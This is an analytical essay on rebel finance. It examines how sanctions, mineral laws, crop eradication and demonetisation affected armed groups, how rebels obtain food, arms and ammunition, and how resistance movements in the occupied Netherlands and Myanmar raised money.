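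Fearon's multiplier of 2.6 therefore probably overstates how much contraband prolongs a war. Guerrilla warfare and the late adoption of contraband would both inflate it, and his data cannot separate either from the effect of the money. The yearly data on smuggling are a better guide because they show when the income began, but they cannot rule out that the groups best able to survive were also the best at finding something to sell.

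## What happens when governments cut off rebel income?

Cutting off rebels' income can weaken them, but it is hard to find a war that ended for that reason alone. Sanctions reduced UNITA's diamond income in Angola while the army was also defeating the group. In eastern Congo, fighting around gold mines increased after the United States passed a law against "conflict minerals". Bans on drug crops have hit farmers hard, and India's withdrawal of most of its banknotes hurt Maoist rebels without stopping them. The effects of these measures are harder to isolate than those of changes in world prices, because governments chose when and where to act, often because the fighting was already bad.

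### Diamonds and the defeat of UNITA

The United Nations Security Council first imposed sanctions on UNITA in 1993, after the group rejected its defeat in the 1992 election and went back to war. The sanctions covered arms, military equipment and fuel, according to a UN panel's report on ReliefWeb. After the 1998 ban on uncertified diamonds, UNITA had to smuggle its stones or pass them off as someone else's. Serious investigation of violations began only in 1999, when a panel of ten experts started tracing UNITA's arms, fuel, diamonds and money. Mollander, who chaired the panel, describes it in *UN Angola Sanctions*.

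UNITA kept selling diamonds, but apparently for much less money. Global Witness estimated that it earned $700 million in 1997. UN investigators estimated that it smuggled out at least $100 million worth in 2000, and found that the sanctions had pushed the trade further underground and onto new routes, according to the Mail & Guardian's *UNITA gem traders go underground* (2001). SouthScan's *Conflict diamonds ban fades as the magic bullet for Africa's civil wars* (2001) reported a later UN finding that smugglers took more than $1 million of diamonds out of Angola every day, with at least a quarter of the trade going to UNITA. UNITA's share would be more than $90 million a year.

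The diamond ban cannot explain the whole fall. UNITA's estimated income dropped to $200 million in 1998, but the ban took effect only in July of that year. At the 1997 rate, UNITA would have earned $350 million before the ban began. If these estimates are roughly right, its income was already falling, and the loss of mining areas is a likely reason. JCK reported that Kofi Annan, then UN Secretary-General, said sanctions "seem to have contributed" to eroding UNITA's military strength. He also noted that the group had lost access to diamond areas and that unidentified planes were still bringing it supplies.

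UNITA returned to full-scale war in December 1998 with an estimated 60,000 troops, according to a campaign report on ReliefWeb. A government offensive in late 1999 captured its headquarters and broke up much of its conventional army. UN News' *Angola* reported that by 2001, UN monitors thought UNITA had no fixed supply lines for arms and far less military capacity, but warned that it might still rearm. In February 2002, soldiers killed its leader, Jonas Savimbi, and UNITA signed a ceasefire within six weeks.

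This timing suggests that military defeat ended the war and that sanctions helped. Estimates of UNITA's diamond income show no new collapse just before the ceasefire. But the government could buy weapons openly with its oil revenue, while the sanctions meant UNITA had to pay smugglers for arms and fuel. UN monitors found that UNITA's network had less ready money after the sanctions, although senior officials held bank accounts, companies or property in at least six countries, according to SADOCC (2001). The sanctions probably did most to stop UNITA from rebuilding a conventional army, which needs fuel, spare parts and heavy ammunition from abroad. In Cunningham and colleagues' terms, that would reduce UNITA's power to target more than its power to resist.

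The Kimberley Process, which extended certification to most of the world's diamond trade, came too late to affect this war. Negotiations began in 2000, and the certificates came into use in January 2003, nine months after the ceasefire.

### A US law and the gold mines of eastern Congo

Section 1502 of the US Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 requires US-listed companies to trace the tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold in their products and report whether the trade financed armed groups in or around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Companies could still legally buy Congolese minerals, but *More legislation, more violence?* (Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt, 2018) explains that many found it easier to buy elsewhere than to document a supply chain and risk bad publicity. The Malaysia Smelting Corporation, which had bought up to 80% of eastern Congo's tin, stopped buying there. Congo's president,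 Joseph Kabila, also banned small-scale mining in three eastern provinces from September 2010 to March 2011.

In practice, gold largely escaped the restrictions because it is easy to smuggle. The ores of the other three metals are bulky and need smelting. Official exports of these ores fell sharply, and satellite images showed forest clearance slowing around their mines but not around gold mines. Some Chinese buyers still took the ores at a large discount.

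*Resource Cursed or Policy Cursed?* (Parker and Vadheim, 2017) uses the economist Mancur Olson's idea of a "stationary bandit" to explain why cutting off rebel income might backfire. An armed group that expects to stay at a mine has a reason to take only part of the miners' earnings, so that they keep digging. If the ore becomes hard to sell, the group may gain more by robbing nearby villages or fighting for a gold mine.

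To test this, Parker and Vadheim combined records of violence from 2004 to 2012 with the locations of 659 small-scale mines. They compared changes after July 2010 in the territories most affected by the law and Kabila's ban with changes elsewhere in eastern Congo. The policies raised the probability of looting by at least 143%, and battles became more likely in territories with gold. In a 2014 draft, Parker and Vadheim reported that supporters of the law claimed a 65% fall in armed groups' profits from tin, tantalum and tungsten. That claim is compatible with the rise in looting, since a group that has lost most of its income from a mine has more reason to rob people.

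Stoop and colleagues repeated the analysis with 2,282 mines and three more years of data. Their main results concern gold:

| Event in an affected territory | Monthly chance before the law | Increase linked to an average number of gold mines | Increase linked to gold mines in the top quarter of territories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looting | 3.7% | 51% | 138% |
| Battle | 12.7% | 44% | 135% |
| Violence against civilians | 11.9% | 28% | 70% |

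Stoop and colleagues calculated the percentages in the middle column by multiplying the estimated effect of each gold mine by 46.8, the average number in an affected territory, so they compare a territory with that many gold mines to one with none. For the average affected territory as a whole, the only statistically significant increases in the data to 2015 were in battles (46%) and riots (233%), and only at the weaker 10% level. There is better evidence that violence shifted towards gold than that it rose everywhere the law applied.

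Rockmore, Rudstein and colleagues (2026), in *The Dodd-Frank Act's Persistent Effect on Violence*, extended the analysis to 2022. They recorded whether each territory had any violence in a given month, which is less sensitive to better reporting than a count of events. In affected territories with an average number of gold mines, the chance of a violent event was 69% higher after the law, and that of a battle 102% higher. They found no overall effect linked to the number of tin, tantalum and tungsten mines. The results for territories grouped by how many of these mines they had are unclear, because the text reports more violence in places with the fewest and the most, while the coefficients in the table are negative, which would mean less.

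Researchers disagree mainly about tin, tantalum and tungsten. Baik and colleagues found in 2024 that violence fell in areas where those minerals are mined, while it rose in gold areas. Rockmore and colleagues object that this study treats 2014, when companies first had to file reports, as the start of the policy. The study's data begin in 2010, so they cover almost no time before buyers began to leave.

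All these studies have trouble separating the law's effects from those of other events in the same provinces. The M23 rebellion, for example, began in North Kivu in 2012 and had political causes that comparing mining territories cannot control for. Fighting may also have spread from affected territories to the ones used for comparison, which would make the estimates too low. The studies measure local violence, so they can't show whether the law lengthened the war. The law did not end the war. A 2024 report by the US Government Accountability Office found that peace and security had not improved, and thousands of people died in new fighting in early 2025, according to RealClearWorld's *Mineral Trade Did Not Cause Conflict in the Congo* (2025).

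Some armed groups replaced mineral income with income from charcoal, cannabis and palm oil, according to UN findings that Stoop and colleagues cite. Miners had fewer options, and many lost their living when the buyers left. Up to 16% of Congo's population depends on small-scale mining.

### Coca eradication in Colombia

Colombia's government sprayed coca fields from the air with the herbicide glyphosate until 2015, with large-scale US support from 1999. It hoped to weaken the FARC and other armed groups by destroying the crop they taxed and traded. But farmers could replant, and armed groups could buy coca elsewhere.

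It is difficult to measure how much coca Colombia's aerial spraying removed, because planes went where there was most of it. In 2006 Colombia promised Ecuador that it would stop spraying within 10 km of their border, and *On the Effects of Enforcement on Illegal Markets*, by Mejía, Restrepo and Rozo, compares fields just inside that strip with similar fields just outside it. Estimates from this and other research suggest that spraying an extra hectare reduced coca by between a few hundredths and about a tenth of a hectare, so even at the top of that range, planes had to spray about ten hectares to remove one. Higher yields also kept cocaine production steady as the planted area shrank.

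Violence tended to rise in sprayed municipalities, mainly through massacres of civilians and fighting between armed groups. Manual eradication had no clear effect. Spraying may have increased violence because it damaged the local economy without establishing a lasting police or government presence. Rival groups could then fight over what was left, and farmers had even less reason to trust the state.

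Paying farmers to give up coca caused different problems. *The Rise and Persistence of Illegal Crops* (2020) finds that coca planting surged from 2014 after the government and the FARC announced a future substitution programme. Farmers who expected payments for removing coca had a reason to plant some first. According to Alvarez's *The Economic Spoiler's Incentive*, FARC dissidents who had rejected the peace agreement used violence to push farmers back into coca once the programme began. Homicides rose most where participating in the programme left civilians exposed.

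The FARC signed its peace agreement in 2016, when coca cultivation had been rising for two years, so a shortage of coca cannot explain why the group stopped fighting. Years of military pressure may have made peace more attractive.

### The Taliban's opium ban

The Taliban taxed and traded opium as rebels, took power in August 2021, and banned poppy cultivation in April 2022. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Afghanistan Opium Survey 2025* (2025) estimates that the area under poppy fell from 232,000 hectares in 2022 to 10,200 in 2025. In Helmand, long the centre of the trade, the area fell from about 122,000 hectares to 142 in one year.

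This ban shows that a former rebel group can give up most of a drug crop once it governs. It cannot show whether opium had sustained the Taliban's war, because they had already won. The Taliban cited religious reasons, but as a government they could also tax imports and legal businesses across the whole country, and they had the police to enforce a ban in places the previous government could barely reach. This fits Haass's finding that rebel groups with firm control of territory used fewer kinds of resource crime than those still contesting it.

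People who held opium when the ban began may have profited, since UNODC found that prices in 2025 were still about five times the pre-ban average. KabulNow (2026) reported a UNODC estimate that stocks could last until the end of 2026. Most farmers had no such stocks, and their income from opium fell from $260 million in 2024 to $134 million in 2025. A hectare of poppy in Helmand still earned about $17,000, compared with $800 for wheat. Farmers left more than 40% of farmland unplanted, partly because of drought. In the northern provinces, 85% of families could not replace their poppy income, according to Euronews' *Afghan farmers suffer heavy losses after Taliban ban opium poppy cultivation* (2025).

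Farmers resisted most in Badakhshan, in the northeast, where clashes over eradication killed several people in May 2024, according to Dawn's *Opium cultivation down 20pc in Afghanistan, UN says* (2025). UNODC also found signs that cultivation had moved abroad. Authorities in two nearby countries destroyed 13,200 hectares of poppy in 2023, more than twice as much as in 2022.

The ban then weakened in 2026. The poppy area rose to more than 43,000 hectares and production increased fivefold to just under 1,500 tonnes, according to Global Issues' *Afghanistan opium production jumps fivefold as farmers find ways round Taliban ban* (2026), but the area was still less than a fifth of its 2022 level. Some farmers hid their poppies among cereals. A Taliban spokesman rejected the findings, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *UNODC reports rise in opium poppy cultivation, production in Afghanistan* (2026).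 In interviews for Bjelica's *Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise* (2026), farmers blamed debt, failed crops and a lack of alternatives. The Taliban seem to find the ban harder to maintain than to impose, because the farmers who obeyed it have become poorer.

### India's banknotes and the Maoists

On 8 November 2016 India's government announced that all 500- and 1,000-rupee notes would stop being legal tender at midnight. These made up 86% of the currency in circulation. People could deposit old notes in a bank until the end of the year, but strict limits on withdrawals left the country short of cash for months.

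Maoist rebels, also called Naxalites, were unusually exposed. According to Chiarotti and Monnet (2019), in *Hit them in the Wallet!*, they spent roughly $60 million a year, raised in cash from mining businesses, public works contractors and traders in tendu leaves, which are used to wrap cigarettes. Each local committee was supposed to collect about three times its annual budget and keep what it did not spend. The rebels hid these reserves in the forest and could not simply take sacks of old notes to a bank.

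On New Year's Eve, Prime Minister Narendra Modi was already claiming that demonetisation had effectively neutralised terrorism and Naxalism, according to Alt News. A think tank linked to the governing party later claimed that it had broken the Maoists' backbone, according to Scroll.in's *Demonetisation broke Maoists' backbone, exposed 'urban Naxals', says BJP think tank's study*. But about five months after the announcement, a Maoist attack at Sukma killed 26 paramilitary police. The rebels had also saved some of their money. A senior police official said they had probably exchanged notes through villagers' bank accounts and the contractors they taxed, though he thought the measure had still affected them, The Quint reported.

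Surrenders increased at first. Newspapers counted 469 Maoists and sympathisers who gave themselves up by the end of November, a record for such a short period. Chiarotti and Monnet then compared 102 affected districts in the years before and after the announcement. Surrenders rose more in heavily forested districts, where rebels could not quickly turn leaves and other produce into cash, and less in those with many public works contractors to extort. In the main model, the difference between a district with many contractors and one with few was about 18 surrenders.

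However, the model adjusts for anything that affected a whole state on a given day, including the general shock of losing the banknotes, so it can show where surrenders rose more but not how many the measure caused in total. The forest result was also no longer statistically significant when Chiarotti and Monnet gave more weight to districts with more past surrenders.

Later results from the same project were somewhat stronger. In the Graduate Institute's *Targeting the Cash Funding of Armed Groups* (2020), Monnet explained that violence fell in the districts with the worst cash shortages, but that the Maoists also redirected some of their violence towards extortion to rebuild their funds. Monnet concluded that such policies can work when rebels who surrender also get help to start again. Fighters whose commanders cannot pay them are more likely to leave if they can earn a living legally.

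India's 2016 demonetisation hurt many people besides the Maoists. *Cash and the Economy* estimates that it reduced employment and output by at least two percentage points in late 2016, though the effects faded over the next few months. The rebels eventually rebuilt some of their savings in the new notes. According to India Today's *Maoists in a Cash-22* (2023), when India withdrew one of these, the 2,000-rupee note, in 2023, police caught a man trying to buy a tractor with a million rupees in those notes. He said the money had come from a Maoist official.

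Maoist violence in India has fallen a great deal, but much of the decline came before the government withdrew high-value banknotes in 2016. The number of affected districts dropped from 223 in 2008 to 106 in 2015, then rose to 126 in 2017. The Press Information Bureau, the government's publicity office, credits a broad strategy of dialogue, security and coordination with cutting violent incidents by 53% from the decade 2004–2014 to the decade 2014–2024.

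### When rebels could replace the money

The rebels' ability to find other income helps to explain these different results:

| Measure | What rebels lost | What they could still use | Main cost to civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNITA sanctions | Legal diamond buyers, and easy access to arms and fuel | Smugglers and hidden assets | Unclear, because the war itself did so much harm |
| Dodd-Frank | Buyers for tin, tantalum and tungsten | Gold, looting and other goods | Lost mining work and more robbery |
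| Coca spraying | Some of the crop in sprayed areas | Replanted coca and other areas | Lost crops and more violence |
| India's demonetisation | Cash savings | Extortion of businesses | A national shortage of cash |

The campaign against UNITA is the most likely success because the army was capturing the group's mines while sanctions made it more expensive to sell diamonds and buy arms. In Congo, armed groups could switch to gold because the state did not control the gold areas either. Smuggling gives rebels some of the same flexibility, so there is reason to doubt that banning any one good will cut off their income.

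India's measure destroyed the rebels' savings but not their sources of income. A group in that position may be weak for a few months and then recover, unless the government uses those months to offer fighters a way out or to take territory. Sanctions and crop bans work more slowly, so rebels have more time to adapt before their money runs out.

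## How do rebels turn money into food, weapons and ammunition?

Rebels usually get their food from the people around them, and they take or buy many of their weapons from the army they are fighting. Money matters most for supplies that nobody nearby can provide, such as fuel, spare parts and heavy ammunition. Even then, it helps only if someone outside the movement will sell the goods and someone can deliver them. A poorer group with a friendly neighbouring country can therefore keep fighting when a richer group without suppliers runs short.

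### Who has to cooperate

A rebel group that sells diamonds has to complete several transactions before it gets food, weapons or ammunition, and each one depends on people who may not belong to the movement.

| Step | What the rebels need | Whose cooperation they depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Selling the goods | Buyers who do not ask for proof of legal origin | Local traders, foreign dealers, processing firms |
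| Keeping and moving the money | Somewhere to hold it and a way to pay suppliers | Couriers, businesses, sometimes banks |
| Buying supplies | Someone willing to sell | Arms brokers, corrupt soldiers, shopkeepers |
| Bringing them in | A usable route | Drivers, pilots, border officials, sometimes a neighbouring government |
| Storing and distributing them | Places and people the army does not watch | Villagers, relatives, supporters |

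UNITA needed nearly all of these people once it was under sanctions. It still earned money from diamonds in 2001, but that money had become much harder to spend.

Some groups skip part of the chain by bartering gems directly for guns, which leaves no money to hide, or by capturing weapons, which requires no broker. The last step is harder to avoid, because somebody always has to carry and store the goods. Loken and Matfess (2023), in *Introducing the Women's Activities in Armed Rebellion (WAAR) project, 1946–2015*, cite research on Sierra Leone which found that women often both fought and did supporting work such as smuggling weapons and gathering intelligence. A count of fighters therefore leaves out many of the people who keep a group supplied, some of whom also need to be fed.

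### Diamonds without a friendly neighbour

Much of the research on contraband assumes that a group with income can buy what it needs. Jennifer Hazen challenged this assumption in *What rebels want* (2013), which draws on dozens of interviews to trace how rebel groups' access to supplies rose and fell during the wars in Sierra Leone, Liberia and Côte d'Ivoire. In a summary for Exploring Geopolitics' *Introducing Jennifer Hazen*, she writes that rebels cannot always get what they need when they need it, and that the most successful groups adapt as circumstances change and build lasting support networks. She also questions how easily rebels can convert one resource into another.

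One of the groups she studied, the Revolutionary United Front (RUF) in Sierra Leone, held rich diamond fields for years but relied heavily on Liberia, where Charles Taylor, a warlord and later president, supplied arms and took diamonds. In 2001 the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Liberia for supporting the RUF. Guinea's army was attacking the group, and British and UN troops were backing the government. The RUF still held important diamond areas when it agreed to disarm that year.

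Liberians United for Reconciliation and Democracy (LURD), which fought Taylor from 1999, had much less mineral income, but Guinea gave it weapons, ammunition and a safe base across the border. LURD reached the Liberian capital in mid-2003, and Taylor left the country that August.

A willing neighbour seems to have helped rebels more than diamonds did in these two wars. The comparison is imperfect because the RUF faced much stronger opponents than LURD did. The two cases are also not independent, since Taylor supplied the rebels in one war and was their target in the other. Côte d'Ivoire's Forces Nouvelles had both advantages. They earned income from cocoa and held northern territory bordering Mali and Burkina Faso, which they controlled for most of a decade.

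Hazen goes too far in concluding that war is always more attractive than peace for groups with enduring networks. Ieng Sary's followers in Cambodia had gems, timber and foreign buyers, and still made peace.

Evidence from eastern Congo covers far more places and also suggests that routes matter, because an ore is worth little to rebels if nobody can ship it. Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, studied how armed groups responded when the price of coltan, an ore used in electronics, rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram in 2000. Traders fly coltan out because it is bulky and the roads are poor. Armed groups took control of mines and taxed their output, but mainly at mines near an airstrip. Gold is easy to carry, and distance from an airstrip made no such difference to how armed groups responded to gold prices.

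### How much food 1,000 people need

Food is the bulkiest regular need of a lightly armed group. Relief agencies plan for 2,100 kilocalories per person per day, the figure in UNHCR, UNICEF, WFP and WHO's *Food and Nutrition Needs in Emergencies* (2002). For 1,000 people over a year, that comes to

1,000 × 2,100 × 365 = 766.5 million kilocalories.

Maize meal provides about 3,600 kilocalories a kilogram, so the group would need about 213 tonnes of it. Fields produce whole grain, which the agencies put at 3,500 kilocalories a kilogram, so the group would need 219 tonnes of that.

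The 2,100 kilocalorie figure is an average for a whole population, including children, that does only light work. A man aged 20 to 59 needs 2,460 kilocalories even with light activity, so a group of mostly male fighters would need about 257 tonnes of grain. Long marches with heavy loads would add to that.

The land required depends on the maize yield. IPBO's *Maize in Africa* (2017) puts the African average at around 2 tonnes a hectare. CCAFS's *Maize productivity must increase four-fold to meet growing demand in Africa* gives 1.7 tonnes for nine countries in 2010. Output and area figures in the Global Yield Gap Atlas's *Maize production in nine Sub-Saharan African countries* imply about 2.3 tonnes more recently.

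| What 1,000 people eat | Maize per year | Land at 1.7 t/ha | Land at 2 t/ha | Land at 2.3 t/ha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,100 kcal a day, as meal | 213 t | 125 ha | 106 ha | 93 ha |
| 2,100 kcal a day, as whole grain | 219 t | 129 ha | 110 ha | 95 ha |
| 2,460 kcal a day, as whole grain | 257 t | 151 ha | 128 ha | 112 ha |

All of these are close to one square kilometre, or 100 hectares. They leave out seed for the next crop, grain that spoils in storage, and any part of the grain discarded in milling.

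Nobody could stay healthy on maize alone. According to the agencies' food tables, 600 grams a day provides enough protein but no vitamin C, and only about 10% of its energy comes from fat, against a recommended minimum of 17%. The agencies' sample rations combine 350 to 450 grams of cereal with beans or peas, oil, fortified flour and salt. A group with plenty of maize would still have to grow or buy other foods.

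Transport is the other difficulty. The 219 tonnes comes to 600 kilograms a day. Porters carry up to 75 kilograms of coltan each from Congo's mines, so supplying 1,000 people would take eight loads of that size every day. A group without trucks therefore has a strong reason to eat what grows nearby.

### Taxing, farming and taking food

A group that grows its own food has to work its fields and protect them from planting to harvest, which makes it easier to find. Taxing farmers avoids most of that work. Sánchez de la Sierra describes one armed group that did this in eastern Congo in 2017, the Nduma Defence of Congo-Rénové (NDC-R). It had 2,377 fighters and administrators, controlled 108 villages and taxed 38,480 adults, collecting a weekly "military ration" of farm produce from them.

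If members ate only maize and each needed 2,460 kilocalories a day, the group would eat about 11.7 tonnes a week, or roughly 300 grams per taxpayer. This is the amount the group would need, which may differ from the amount it took. Still, the estimate suggests that a group with about 16 taxpayers per member can feed itself without ruining them, while a group that controls only a few villages would have to take much more from each household.

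The NDC-R also raised money, which it could use to buy goods that farmers do not grow. It counted each village's population, charged a monthly tax per head and gave taxpayers tokens, much as the Belgian colonial government had done. It also sold mining permits, charged tolls, held monopolies on beer, spirits and cigarettes, and took 10% of businesses' turnover, a rate it set to compete with the state's.

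To find out when armed groups build systems like this, Sánchez de la Sierra sent surveyors to 239 villages and their 411 mining sites in North and South Kivu. They worked with village elders and people in the mining trade to reconstruct each place's history from 1995 onwards. The results depend on what was easy to tax:

- **Coltan** is hard to hide. When its price rose, armed groups settled at the mines, offered protection and taxed the sacks on their way out.
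- **Gold** is easy to hide. When its price rose, groups charged miners for permission to work and moved into the villages where miners' families spent the money. There they taxed people and food-market sales, and set up tax offices and courts.

Armed groups often attacked the places they came to tax. The share of coltan-mining municipalities that they attacked rose by 65 percentage points in 2000, compared with 25 points for gold-mining ones. Afterwards, households did better under militias, or under Congolese soldiers who ran their own illegal tax rackets, than with no armed group in control, but they did no better under groups from outside the area. Armed groups may choose villages that are getting richer, which could explain this result, so Sánchez de la Sierra also studied what happened when a 2003 peace agreement made many of the groups leave, and reached the same broad conclusion.

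His evidence relies on people's memories of events up to two decades earlier, and they recalled prices so unreliably that he used US mineral prices for his main results. The study also measures taxes and armed control, not food supply, so the link to food comes mainly from the NDC-R example and the taxes on food markets.

Some groups take food by force. This requires no tax office, but farmers who expect to lose everything have little reason to plant or stay. Losing the ability to tax can push a group into plunder. Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues found in *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence* that when a Congolese military operation stopped rebels from collecting taxes, they plundered the people they had taxed. Parker and Vadheim found much the same after buyers stopped buying Congo's minerals.

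### Weapons from the other side

In *From Under Their Noses*, Jackson (2010) argues that most rebel groups get their weapons and ammunition by theft, ambush and corruption, partly because importing arms takes money and a sponsor. He finds that government stockpiles are especially important early in a war. Contraband income may therefore matter less for getting a group's first rifles than for supplying a larger force later.

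An older count seems to contradict him. Mehltretter, in a thesis on arms and civil war, summarises a 1998 study by Sislin and colleagues of ethnic conflicts in the 1990s. They could identify sources of arms in 38 conflicts, and many had more than one:

- imports in 31 conflicts (82%);
- domestic sources, such as personal weapons, raids and battlefield capture, in 19 (50%);
- the groups' own production in 7 (18%).

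Sislin and colleagues had expected domestic sources to be the most common, and they suspected that the press reports foreign shipments more readily than stolen rifles. The two studies can also both be right because Sislin and colleagues counted conflicts, not guns. A war in which rebels imported one crate of guns and captured 5,000 rifles would count once under each heading.

Foreign backing is common but far from universal. Mehltretter reports that 227 of 518 rebel groups in data from Uppsala received arms from outside supporters in at least one year of conflict, while the other 291 never did. He found no group-level data on how much each source contributed. Pamp, Mehltretter and colleagues (2025) have since published data on the arsenals of 270 groups in *Introducing the Rebels' Armament Dataset (RAD)*. In the thesis version of the dataset, 223 of the 270 had light weapons such as mortars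 or portable missile launchers, and 125 had at least one major weapon such as a tank or artillery piece. More than 40% of the entries come from government seizures, so the data are better evidence of what armies recovered than of how rebels got it.

There are more direct measurements from the central Sahel. Conflict Armament Research, which traces weapons in war zones, examined more than 700 weapons that security forces had recovered from jihadist groups in Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger between 2015 and 2023. Its report *Point-Blank* states that at least a fifth had come from the custody of eight North and West African states. The true share is almost certainly higher, according to a commentary on ReliefWeb. Many of the guns dated from the 1960s and 1970s and could have had several owners since leaving an armoury.

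Jihadist groups in the Sahel got their newer weapons "mainly, if not exclusively" by attacking the region's armed forces, according to allAfrica's *Where Do Jihadist Groups in the Sahel Get Their Weapons?*. Armed groups also capture larger equipment this way. The World's *How stolen weapons keep groups like Boko Haram in business* (2019) reports that, after an attack on a Nigerian army base at Metele, the Islamic State's West African branch boasted of taking four tanks. The director of the Small Arms Survey, a research group, told The World that forces lose more weapons than many of their commanders realise.

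The collapse of a state can release weapons on a much larger scale. *Investigating Libya Cross-border Weapon Transfers to the Sahel* describes how large parts of Libya's stockpile escaped government control in 2011. But ADF's *Weapons Looted From Militaries Fuel Sahel Jihadist Violence* (2025) reports that Conflict Armament Research found no evidence that jihadists in the central Sahel systematically relied on long-range supplies from Libya or elsewhere. It also reports that only 7% of the seized weapons were made and exported to the region after 2011. The rest could still include older Libyan weapons that changed hands many times on the way south.

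### Black markets and workshops

Rebels with money can also buy weapons from dealers, other armed groups or soldiers. Small Arms Survey (2005) describes an "ant trade" in which a steady trickle of weapons builds up into large stocks.

In parts of Syria, people traded arms openly. ARES's *Analysing the Arms Trade in Opposition-controlled Syria* (2021) recorded more than 800 trades on online platforms and messaging services from November 2020 to January 2021. Most were offers to sell, so the count is a better measure of what was available than of what people bought.

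Rebels who buy weapons on the market still depend on trafficking routes. In 2023, an offensive by Malian forces and Russia's Wagner Group disrupted established routes in northern Mali, and the price of illegal arms rose significantly, according to *Arms trafficking routes into northern Mali have been disrupted*, a bulletin from the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC). A group with the same income could then buy fewer weapons. Traffickers began to open new routes, including some towards northern Nigeria.

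The same bulletin warns that weapons from the current war in Sudan may be starting to reach northern Mali. If so, the war in Sudan is making it cheaper to keep fighting in Mali. The evidence is tentative, but Sudan has long had weapons to spare. A 2009 estimate put the number of small arms and light weapons in Sudan and South Sudan at about 2.7 million, and Small Arms Survey (2014) notes that civilians, rebels and tribal militias had more than two-thirds of them.

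Few groups make their own weapons, and most of those that do make simple small arms. The Tamil Tigers were an exception and reportedly built armoured vehicles and partly submerged boats. Workshops need materials, skilled people and a safe place to work. PBS's *Where Are Syria's Weapons Coming From?* reports that five rebel battalions in Syria's Idlib province shared one workshop, and each had to find its own materials. Syrian rebels also captured weapons, bought them from corrupt government soldiers and smuggled them in from Turkey and Iraq. The Small Arms Survey found in six case studies that sources of weapons complement one another and that the mix changes during a war, so cutting off one source may not disarm a group.

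### Why ammunition is harder to replace than guns

Rebels need a continuing supply of ammunition even if they never lose a gun, because a rifle can last for decades but a cartridge works only once. Many of the guns seized in the Sahel, for example, were half a century old, but Conflict Armament Research's *Stray Bullets* found that a growing proportion of the ammunition was less than ten years old when it left official custody. A significant proportion had most likely come from the stocks of states in the central Sahel.

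A general rate of ammunition use would mean little, because a group may fire almost nothing for weeks and then use up months of stock in one battle. A common rifle cartridge weighs about 16 grams. If, to take an illustrative figure, 1,000 fighters each fired 1,000 rounds a year, they would use about 16 tonnes of ammunition, less than a tenth of the weight of their maize.

Rebels depend on different people for food and ammunition. Food is heavy, but nearby farmers can usually grow it. Rifle ammunition is light enough to carry a long way, but few rebel groups can make it in quantity, so most have to buy it, get it from a sponsor or capture it from soldiers. A group that relies on capture has to keep attacking to stay supplied, and each attack uses up some of its ammunition. Contraband income can free a group from this need to attack if there is someone to buy from, and it may let the group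 survive a year of little fighting that would otherwise leave it without ammunition.

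## How have movements raised money when the enemy controlled the banks?

Movements have mostly borrowed from people who expected them to win, and found someone inside the enemy's financial system, or beyond its reach, to hold and move the money. The Dutch resistance raised much of the money for its secret welfare fund by defrauding the occupied country's central bank. Opponents of Myanmar's military have raised more than $150 million since the 2021 coup, but they keep losing accounts and donors because the military controls banks and mobile payments. The Chinese Communists at Yan'an issued their own currency but still had to sell salt and opium outside their territory to pay for imports.

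All three needed money for food and weapons, and also to support officials, strikers, refugees or families in hiding. Most of these people bought what they needed in markets that the enemy controlled or could cut off.

### Loans and a bank fraud in the occupied Netherlands

The National Support Fund began with help for sailors' families. When Germany occupied the Netherlands in 1940, many Dutch merchant seamen were abroad and kept sailing for the Allies, and their families lost the seamen's pay. Walraven van Hall, a banker, helped to raise money for the families. Schaap's *Walraven van Hall* dates the founding of the seamen's fund, a second fund for people on land, and the National Support Fund to 1941 to 1943. In 1943 van Hall decided to support people in hiding and the large resistance organisations too, according to TracesOfWar, a website on the history of the Second World War.

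At first most of the money came from gifts. Diplomat Magazine's *Financing the Resistance* (2018) explains that as costs grew, van Hall and his brother Gijs also took loans that they promised to repay after the war. Lenders needed proof of the loan, but an ordinary receipt could have sent both sides to prison. Van Hall therefore gave them out-of-date share certificates or one-guilder notes and recorded the numbers, according to the blog City Economist (2015). Anyone who searched a lender's house without knowing the system would not recognize these papers as receipts.

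Lenders also needed a reason to expect repayment. The Dutch government in exile in London guaranteed several large bank loans, according to Joods Monument's *Nationaal Steun Fonds*. Those banks could expect repayment if Germany was defeated, even if van Hall did not survive. City Economist reports that the Dutch authorities repaid every loan after the war.

Loans raised only about 9 million guilders. TracesOfWar reports that donations, tax evasion and an operation with treasury notes raised the rest, more than 60 million. The total was about $26 million at the official exchange rate just after the war.

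The treasury notes were short-term government IOUs kept in the central bank's vault. The resistance had forgeries made, bank staff exchanged them for the real notes, and the fund cashed the real ones. The bank's director was pro-German, so the fraud depended on staff willing to deceive him. Diplomat Magazine puts the proceeds at 50 million guilders, which would be around 70% of everything the fund raised.

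Accounts differ on what was forged. City Economist describes banknotes, while TracesOfWar and Wolthekker, a Dutch study of van Hall, describe treasury notes. Treasury notes are more plausible, because forged banknotes good enough to spend would hardly have needed swapping for real ones. Wolthekker adds that the fund kept an office in an Amsterdam club very near the central bank.

Distributing the money took far more people than raising it. TracesOfWar counts 1,900 workers, and in the summer of 1944 the fund was supporting about 10,000 families and 8,000 Jews in hiding. There was roughly one worker for every nine or ten families or individuals because people had to deliver the cash by hand. After the government in London called a rail strike in September 1944, the fund also supported railway workers.

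Each of those workers could give others away. The Germans arrested and killed 82 of about 2,000, including van Hall and the fund's other founder, Iman van den Bosch. Johan van Lom, a lawyer in the resistance, betrayed one of its leaders in exchange for the freedom of a family friend. That betrayal, and apparently not the money trail, led the Germans to van Hall. They arrested him in January 1945 and shot him in February, less than three months before the liberation.

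City Economist notes that van Hall recruited relatives because he could trust them. This probably helped keep the identities of bank insiders and donors secret, but it could not protect him from betrayal by someone elsewhere in the resistance.

### Myanmar's bonds and unbuilt flats

Myanmar's military seized power in February 2021 and took control of the central bank. Members of the ousted parliament and representatives of ethnic minorities formed a rival administration, the National Unity Government (NUG). No foreign government pays its bills. The United States froze about $1.1 billion of Myanmar's assets after the coup, but *Sustaining Funding for Myanmar’s Spring Revolution* (Abuza, 2023) reports that as of May 2023 it had neither given the money to the NUG nor lent against it.

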